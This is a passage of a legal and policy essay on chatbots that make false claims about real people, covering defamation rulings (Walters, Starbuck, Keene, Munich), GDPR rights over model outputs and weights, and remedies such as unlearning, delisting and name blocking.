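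Defamation law gives the hospital no remedy for false praise, because it protects people against false statements that damage their reputations. A test of a chatbot should therefore include false praise as well as false accusations, even though the court cases are all about accusations.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The ruling in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists five things a plaintiff must show to win a defamation case in Delaware. The statement must be defamatory, refer to the plaintiff, and reach a third party. The third party must understand that it is defamatory, and it must cause injury. Anywhere in the United States, a public figure must also prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant, with or without spite, knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

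Mark Walters, the radio host in the table, brought what was apparently the first American libel suit over a chatbot's output. The journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. As the ABA Journal reports, ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link. After more questions, it falsely told him that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the claim was untrue and never published it.

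On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a trial to settle. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that she had earlier refused to dismiss the case and that she granted summary judgment for three independent reasons.

The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had shown him repeated disclaimers, and he knew from experience that its output could be fabricated. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had also warned him that it had no information about the period when the complaint was filed.

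Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would make things up. Cason replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took, which would be strict liability rather than negligence. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading", and Walters offered no expert to contradict this.

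Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. He couldn't get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the case was so weak that others can learn little from it. He points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that suits of this kind have no future if a disclaimer is enough to defeat a claim, and that OpenAI, as the leading company, largely sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. Riehl was also an unusual reader. A landlord asking about a prospective tenant may never have caught a chatbot inventing anything, and may not spend 90 minutes checking.

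### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI tools made 22 defamatory statements about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and claims that he has a criminal record. He alleges that the tools fabricated both the statements and their sources. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Superior Court of Delaware denied Google's motion to dismiss the case. At this stage the court provisionally accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and decides only whether he could possibly win. Adams therefore made no finding on whether the statements are false or Google was at fault. She also didn't decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for its motion that it can.

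Google relied on *Walters* to argue that its disclaimers would stop a reasonable reader from believing the answers. Adams replied that the Georgia court had reached its conclusion after the parties exchanged evidence, which showed what warnings Riehl had received. She had no evidence of which warnings Google's users saw. She added that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a recipient believed the statement.

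Starbuck alleges that the chatbot generated answers stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was calling the chatbot unreliable while relying on its answers. It also argued that manipulative prompts had produced the answer about bias. In an earlier public response, quoted in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, a spokesperson similarly said that someone "creative enough" can get a chatbot to say something misleading. Adams declined to assume, before any evidence, that none of the chatbot's statements were true.

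The admissions are probably very weak evidence. A model's weights contain no count of the people who have asked about Starbuck, and a precise seven-digit number is the kind of detail a model might invent. Google's records would be much better evidence of how many people received the statements, and Starbuck may be able to get them now that the case can proceed.

His evidence that Google knew about the problem is more promising. He complained publicly about Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Google's legal department also received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. Google objected that his complaint doesn't quote the letters. Adams answered that the letters might have identified the same false statements, and that Google hadn't produced them either. The letters can't have quoted the 22 outputs, which all came later,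 but they could have reported earlier versions of the same accusations.

One claim on Starbuck's list, that he was involved in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, appears four times in two weeks. Meta's chatbot had earlier made a similar false claim, and he sued Meta over it in April 2025. Google's and Meta's chatbots could have drawn on the same web page, or both could have generated the claim from his politics. By August 2025, news stories about the Meta lawsuit also mentioned him alongside the riot, so Google's tools could have picked up the false claim from those stories and presented it as fact.

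### Keene v. Google and the other American disputes

In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois let part of Keene's case against Google go forward. Google had argued in January that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026), a legal news report. Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows AI lawsuits, reports that the court treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact that it couldn't resolve on a motion to dismiss. The site describes Keene as a limited public figure who will have to prove actual malice.

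In an amended complaint filed on 14 October 2026, Keene alleges that he complained to Google three times in 2025, that it privately apologised for an "unknown error", and that false statements continued until late September 2026. Of the four new statements he lists, only one, from June 2026, repeats the life sentence. The others call him a drug and gun dealer and a former drug "kingpin", and describe a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene denies ever selling guns, facing a weapons charge or being a kingpin. If the allegations are true, the June statement is the best evidence that the original error came back. The other three may be new errors that Google hadn't heard about.

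Other disputes ended or stalled before any court decided whether the chatbot's statements were defamatory. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, reports that Meta settled with Starbuck for an undisclosed sum and made him an adviser on political bias and invented answers. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over an AI Overview that allegedly said the state's attorney general was suing the company. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline. Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, dropped his planned claim against OpenAI, mainly because of the cost. As of 15 November 2026, the outlet had found no award of damages in any of the five disputes it followed, including *Walters* and *Starbuck*.

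All three American plaintiffs in these rulings count as public figures, at least for now. A private person such as Orrick would usually need to prove only negligence, an easier standard that Walters still failed to meet.

### The Munich ruling

A German court went further on 28 May 2026, when the Regional Court of Munich I ordered Google to stop making certain claims about two related publishing companies. The plaintiffs were companies and the order was a preliminary injunction, so the court wasn't deciding whether a named person should receive damages.

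The false claims appeared when someone searched for the companies with the word "scam". TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* reports that Google's AI overview called them "known for dubious business practices". The claims before the court included luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and changing names to avoid identification. UTS (2026), an Australian university, notes that Google's autocomplete had suggested "scam", so a user could search for it without being hostile to the companies.

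For ordinary search results, Google can argue that it only points to what others have written. The editors' headnotes to the judgment, LG München I (2026), describe AI Overviews as Google's own content and Google as directly liable for them. On this view, Google can't use the protections that European law gives to hosts and search engines. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the overviews are worded differently from their sources and contain claims found in none of them. If the court treated them as search results, people harmed by invented claims would have no remedy, because there would be no source author to sue.

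Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the answers. The court replied that the cited sources didn't support the claims, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. A user who checked the sources would therefore have found the error, but only after reading the accusation. The court ordered Google to pay 80% of the costs and each publisher 10%, which suggests that the publishers didn't win on every point. Google plans to appeal, but the injunction applies in the meantime, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

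The publishers had complained to Google in February. Google replied that it couldn't process the complaint and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and Google asked for more information. Munich Regional Court I (2026) records that the same searches meanwhile produced different summaries, some with warnings not to confuse one of the names with a "dubious" one. The original overview may therefore have mixed up two businesses, though the warnings don't establish that it did.

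Other German courts may not follow the Munich decision. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes an emerging debate that includes a decision by the Regional Court of Berlin II days later. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

### What a test could add to a case

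Lawyers argue about several things a tester can measure, including whether a source existed. The tester should save every answer with the pages it cites, because those pages may change before a court looks at them a year later. If none of the cited pages contains the accusation, the tester can ask the same question about similar people. In the Munich case, this would mean searching for ten other publishers with the word "scam". If the overview accused most of them of subscription traps, that word would be the likely cause. If it accused only the plaintiffs, the tester should look for pages about them or about a company with a similar name.

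The same records help to answer the objection that creative prompts produced the accusation, provided the tester keeps each conversation in full. If a tester asks "Who is Tilda Orrick?" from a new account and the chatbot falsely says in 15% of runs that Orrick has a criminal conviction, Google can't blame manipulation. An accusation that appears only after twenty leading questions is much weaker evidence that ordinary users see it.

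A complaint letter meant to show that a company had notice should include the exact question and answer, the product, the date, and evidence that the accusation is false. It should also describe the accusation in general terms, so that a slightly reworded version doesn't count as a new error. If Starbuck had attached such letters to his lawsuit, Adams wouldn't have had to speculate about what Google knew. Notice alone wouldn't prove actual malice, because the plaintiff must show what the people responsible for the answers knew or recklessly ignored.

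A single saved answer can show that an error came back after notice. It takes much more to show that the error has gone. If a chatbot still makes the accusation in 10% of answers, ten clean answers in a row will occur about 35% of the time:

0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Bringing that chance below 5% takes 29 clean answers, and more if the answers aren't independent. Testing only the question in the original complaint would be a mistake, since a company could fix the answer to that question and leave the others unchanged.

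An answer's wording partly determines whether a reader would take it as fact. A coder can separate answers that assert the accusation from those that doubt it, and screenshots can show where the disclaimer appeared, but neither method measures what readers believe. Magnussen and Böhme cite a study by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants tended to trust advice from AI more than advice from experts, though trusting advice isn't the same as believing an accusation.

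Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a collection of posts by the law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error. An employer who thinks an accusation is only 30% likely to be true may still decide not to hire the person. An experiment could measure this by showing people an accusation about an invented job applicant, with a disclaimer for a randomly chosen half, and asking everyone whether they would offer an interview. A control group would see the same application without the accusation. If both groups that saw the accusation rejected the applicant far more often than the control group, the disclaimer would have done little to protect the applicant's reputation.

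## Privacy rights over what a model says about a person

Defamation law is little use against a false credential, but European data-protection law covers flattering errors as well as damaging ones. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information that relates to an identifiable person, and people can use most of their rights under it without proving harm. Five of its provisions matter here:

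- Access: Orrick can ask an organisation whether it holds data about her and get a copy.
- Accuracy: the organisation must take every reasonable step to keep the data correct, even if she never complains.
- Correction: she can make the organisation put wrong data right.
- Erasure: she can make it delete data in certain cases, for instance if it had no legal basis for using them.
- Objection: she can tell it to stop using the data, and it must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

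Organisations can refuse some requests. Freedom of expression, for example, usually lets a newspaper keep an accurate article online.

These rights suit a customer database, where each person has a row that a clerk can print, edit or delete. A claim about Orrick can be in four places, and only the web page is much like that row:

| Right | Web page | Search index | Model weights | Generated answer |
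|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone can read it | Anyone can search for her name | There is no list of facts to copy | Answers vary between runs |
| Correction | The author edits it | The engine collects the new version | There is no single entry to edit | The next answer may repeat the error |
| Erasure | The author deletes it | The engine drops the result | Unlearning or retraining | A filter, and deletion of saved chats |
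| Objection | A request to the author | A delisting request | An opt-out before training | A request to stop answering about her |

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune that he was that figure (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts. OpenAI also answered his request for access to his data, but noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2024), describes the reply as apparently incomplete. The case went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission and was still pending in late 2025.

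OpenAI may not have been able to give a complete reply. It can list the chats and account details it holds under someone's name, but nobody can print out what the model's weights contain about that person. The closest substitute would be for OpenAI to run a test like Staufer's on what the model says about the person and send them the results.

Correcting a generated answer is also difficult because deleting one wrong answer doesn't change how often the chatbot makes the error. A chatbot that gives the wrong date in 30% of runs will still do so after the deletion. A useful request would therefore ask the company to reduce that rate and show that it has done so.

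### Whether the weights contain personal data

If the claim about Orrick's prize exists only in the chatbot's answers, a company can comply with the law by blocking those answers, but it may have to change the model if the weights also contain the claim.

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a model's weights contain no personal data. It reasoned that a model splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anybody. Training only produces numbers that make "ller" more likely in some contexts to follow "Mü" than "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort. The EU's top court has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but the authority argued that each of those links directly to a particular person, while weights capture general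 patterns.

The authority also considered experiments in which researchers extracted personal details from models. It said that a model can produce a correct detail by coincidence, and that ruling this out usually takes expertise, money and the original training text. The court disregards ways of identifying people that are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and the authority thought extracting details from a model might be both.

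The argument from fragments isn't convincing, because single letters don't identify anyone either, yet a page of them can. The test should be whether the numbers together connect a full name with a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li found that they can, at least in small models trained on varied biographies. The argument about effort is better, but it works for Orrick and not for celebrities, whose dates of birth GPT-4o usually completed correctly when given simple fill-in prompts.

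The Hamburg paper adds that nobody can adjust particular weights without putting the whole model at risk. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that people's rights extend to information inside a model, and it cites research in which engineers altered specific facts in a model. If an engineer can change a model's answer about where someone was born without changing most of its other answers, the weights must contain something fairly specific about that person.

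In 2018, Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards similarly argued in *Algorithms that remember* that attacks which recover training data could bring some models within the legal definition of personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, cites their paper in its December 2024 opinion on AI models (EDPB 2024).

Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form. Authorities should therefore judge each model separately. For a model to count as anonymous, there must be an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting training data about a person directly from the model and of a user obtaining such data, intentionally or not, by asking it questions. Both assessments take account of every means that people are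 reasonably likely to use.

These likelihoods must be insignificant for "any data subject". Taken literally, this means that a model fails if it can recall one celebrity's birthday from its training. Nearly every large chatbot would then run on a model that isn't anonymous, but that wouldn't show that the model contains anything about Orrick. The law firm VISCHER takes this middle view in *Language models with and without personal data*. It argues that a model contains only the few personal data that it memorised because they appeared often in training, and that the right prompt is needed to retrieve them.

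The EU's top court has since made identifiability depend more on who holds the data. Mondaq's *It's nothing personal* explains that coded data may not be personal for a company that can't link them to individuals, which could help companies that train models on other people's datasets. The court's approach should help less with a public chatbot, because anyone who can type Orrick's name has the key VISCHER describes.

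Staufer defines personal data in a model as any factual link between a person, a property and a value that the model has learned well enough for someone to recover it. Under the GDPR, the person must also be identifiable and the means of recovery reasonably likely to be used. A tester can apply this definition to one fact at a time. For example, the link between Orrick, "award received" and the translation prize could be personal data in one model and absent from another.

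The definition is less helpful for false statements, since it covers only factual links. The EDPB's opinion is broader because it mentions both accurate and inaccurate data that people can extract from a model. A chatbot that guesses Orrick's native language from her name has produced information about an identifiable person, even though it hasn't memorised anything about her.

### Rulings and guidance since 2024

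In May 2025, a German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that the Hamburg authority abandoned its 2024 view during the hearing. Her sources are two attendees, one from the plaintiff's side and one independent observer. The court let Meta go ahead anyway. In August, a court in Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a similar application because it saw no urgency. Both applications were about whether Meta could train its models, so they are weak evidence of what a finished model contains.

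The Cologne ruling does affect claims people make about themselves. The GDPR normally prohibits processing sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. As Freshfields (2025) explains, the court held that the ban does not apply when people post such data about themselves in a public profile or comment, because they have deliberately made the data public. For sensitive data posted by others, the court had to rely on principles from a case about search engines. If Orrick mentions an illness in a public post, a company may therefore be able to train on that information more easily than if a neighbour had mentioned it.

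Other authorities take seriously the possibility that models memorise data. Germany's federal authority, BfDI (2025), said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. According to DLA Piper (2026), the French authority published a method in January 2026 for suppliers to assess and document whether a model falls under the GDPR.

Courts in copyright cases disagree on a similar question, whether a model's weights contain copies of works it was trained on. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that a Munich court found song lyrics in the weights of OpenAI's models, within days of a British ruling that an image model's weights contain no copies of copyrighted works. In July 2026, the Munich court also ruled against the music generator Suno. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed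 AI Music Training Infringing*, the court inferred that the model had memorised songs from the long and complex matches between them and its outputs. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the Suno judgment isn't final and that the OpenAI case is on appeal.

The law professor Philipp Hacker calls the question about personal data "structurally parallel" (Hacker (2026)), but short, common facts are weaker evidence of memorisation than song lyrics are. A model is very unlikely to produce a whole verse of a song by chance, while it could easily produce "Orrick speaks Portuguese" that way. A court that inferred memorisation from such facts would often be wrong. A full date of birth would be much better evidence.

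### What each remedy leaves in place

In the earlier example, a chatbot asserted that Orrick had won the prize in 70% of runs with search on and 40% with search off. On the assumption that the two routes are independent, retrieval alone would have been enough in 50% of runs. Suppose the claim were false and she wanted to get rid of it. If each remedy worked perfectly, the rates would become:

| Remedy | Search on | Search off |
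|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% |
| Every page with the claim removed | 40% | 40% |
| Pages delisted for her name | 40% to 70% | 40% |
| Association unlearned, or model retrained without the pages | 50% | 0% |
| Pages removed and association unlearned | 0% | 0% |
| Name blocked in outputs | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the pages stops a chatbot from retrieving them once search tools have dropped their copies, but it doesn't stop the model from recalling what it learned from them in training. Orrick can take down her own website in a minute, but she would have to ask each festival to change its programme, and if a festival has closed, there may be no one to ask.

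Delisting removes a page from search results for a person's name but leaves it online. According to Staufer, Google receives about 47,000 delisting requests a month, 84% of them from private individuals. Its approval rate ranges from 48.2% to 96.8% across sensitive categories such as crime, ethnicity and home addresses. The rate is only 3.4% to 34.4% across a group of categories that includes professional information and content that people wrote themselves, presumably in part because people can often delete their own pages.

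A chatbot may still find a delisted page if it searches without Orrick's name, for example by rewriting a question about her as "Portuguese translation prize 2025", or if it uses a search engine that never received her request. The rate with search on could therefore be from 40%, if delisting hides the page completely, to 70%, if delisting has no effect.

Blocking a person's name gives the best figures in the table without changing the underlying model. Microsoft blocked Martin Bernklau's name in Copilot. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, both of whom it had falsely accused. Another was David Mayer, a name many people share. OpenAI unblocked that name and said one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

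Blocking a person's name also removes all the true information about them. Readers who want Bernklau's court reports can't ask Copilot for them by his name, and a block on "Tilda Orrick" would also hide the dentist of the same name in Leeds. A question that leaves out the name, such as one about "the translator who won the 2025 prize", might still get past the block. Staufer and Morehouse describe safeguards of this kind as easy to bypass and hard to match to the risk a particular person faces. Each block also covers only one company's product.

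Whether a block satisfies the law depends on whether privacy rights extend to a model's weights, which is disputed. The Hamburg authority took the view in 2024 that people can demand correction or erasure only for a system's inputs and outputs, so a reliable block could be enough. noyb argues that the GDPR applies equally to data inside the system, and that hiding a false date of birth doesn't correct it.

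Unlearning is meant to remove the association itself. Engineers can train the model further with a penalty for producing the unwanted text, or try to find and alter the parts of the network that supply a fact. They can also train a second model to imitate the first on everything except the data to be removed. All of these methods require an exact list of what to remove, which Staufer's test is meant to provide.

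Staufer warns that attackers can often recover information a model has supposedly forgotten, and that facts are so entangled in a model that it is hard to confirm one has been removed. In his tests, Llama 3.1 8B often passed with one phrasing of a fact and failed with another, so a company that checked only one phrasing after an edit could easily miss an association that another would reveal. Entanglement can also cause side effects. For example, a model that forgets Orrick won the prize may start naming someone else as the winner.

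Retraining from scratch without the pages is the most thorough way to remove personal data from a model's weights, and by far the most expensive. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* explains that authorities may order a company to erase a dataset or retrain a model after unlawful training. The Hamburg paper held that unlawful training doesn't affect the lawfulness of using the finished model. Retraining also fails if the company misses a copy of the text, and it doesn't change older versions of an open model that people have already downloaded.

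For most people, the practical alternative to having a model retrained is to wait for the next one. Companies replace their models often, so if Orrick removes a false claim from the web before the next crawl, the next model may never learn it. She can also object to training in advance. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission reminded people of their right to opt out. But Pesch notes that Meta's objection form covers only future use, so it doesn't affect a model already trained on the posts.

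### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

None of the remedies for web pages would have helped Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile who asked ChatGPT who he was. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) quotes ChatGPT's answer that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He has never been accused of a crime. But he has three sons, and the answer gave his real home town and nearly the right age gap between two of them.

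The true details suggest that the model had stored something about Holmen, but it may have guessed them. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, and stories about crimes against children often involve siblings a few years apart. If the same model, with search off, had also called some invented Norwegian men murderers from Trondheim, the match with Holmen would look like coincidence. This matters for the remedy because unlearning can't remove an association the model never stored.

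Holmen complained to OpenAI and got what noyb calls a template answer. In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data-protection authority. The complaint asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output, restrict its use of Holmen's data, and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him. It also suggested a fine.

By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when people asked who someone was, and it no longer told the false story about Holmen. noyb concedes that this ended the false answers but argues that the incorrect data may remain in the model. If it does, the story could return whenever the chatbot answers without searching, and testing the chatbot with search on would not show this. Similarly, a model may still recall what was on a web page after the page has been deleted and the chatbot can no longer retrieve it.

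Fine-tuning the model for accuracy could also leave Holmen worse off. To answer questions about his family correctly, it would have to learn facts about a private person who never wanted to be in the model. It would be better for the model to answer that it has no reliable information about him.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over the complaint as lead authority in 2025, and noyb (2025) still listed the case as pending in late November 2026. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, suggests that whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. The story about Holmen would probably count, because it read like a news report and used his full name.

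### Privacy risks of the audit

People can't ask a company to correct an answer they don't know about, so they need a way to test their own names. In Staufer and Morehouse's studies of their audit tool LMP2, 72% of participants wanted control over what models associate with their names. The figure may not hold for everyone, since the people most worried about privacy might refuse to enter personal details in such a tool. GPT-4o probably inferred many of its correct answers from the name. In those cases there may be no stored association to erase, and control could only mean stopping the model from guessing.

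The first risk of a test is that it sends the person's name and the contents of the questions to a company. Asking "Was Tilda Orrick ever treated for depression?" puts a suspicion about her health on the company's servers, even if the chatbot replies that it doesn't know. LMP2 also sends the first two letters of the true answer, which its random decoys don't always disguise.

A test can also create a profile that didn't exist. Suppose a festival programme names Orrick's town, a choir newsletter mentions that she sings on Tuesdays, and a podcast gives her daughter's age. Each detail was published for a harmless reason, but a chatbot that combines them tells a stranger when a child may be at home without her mother.

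In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an auditing agent that built profiles of people from public sources, typically starting with just a full name and an affiliation. Each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3, and over 90% of the facts were accurate. A profile of 50 facts could still contain up to five errors, and a reader couldn't tell which facts were wrong.

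The researchers distinguish facts that an ordinary search finds, facts that a model infers from context, and patterns that appear only when an agent combines several sources. Unlearning would help little against any of these, because the agent reads live pages. They also reviewed ten large social platforms and found that half explicitly use what people publish for their AI features. In some recent incidents, AI services kept showing profiles, including phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts. The researchers attribute this to the memory of large models, but a saved copy of the page or profile would have the same effect and would be much easier for the company to delete.

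A careful tester would check a fixed list of claims, never ask a chatbot to find everything it can about the person, and use an account that isn't connected to an inbox. The Data Protection Commission warns that when someone gives an AI agent access to their private messages, the people who sent those messages probably won't know. Several companies had planned to train models on such messages and have now promised the regulator not to.

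A full record of answers is useful in court, but keeping it creates a further risk because it contains accusations, some of them false. If the tester publishes the record, those accusations become available on the web. Holmen chose to make his case public, and pages that connect his name with the invented murders will probably stay on the web for years. People who have never heard of the test can't choose whether the answers about them are made public.

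Journalists have good reasons to test answers about a politician's public role without permission. It is harder to justify testing answers about a private person's health, family or sexual orientation without permission. An employer who does so and stores the answers may have to give the applicant the same rights of access and correction as the chatbot's company does. Even with Orrick's consent, a test of her name may produce answers that describe the troubles of the dentist in Leeds, who hasn't consented. The tester should record that a namesake error occurred and delete the dentist's details.
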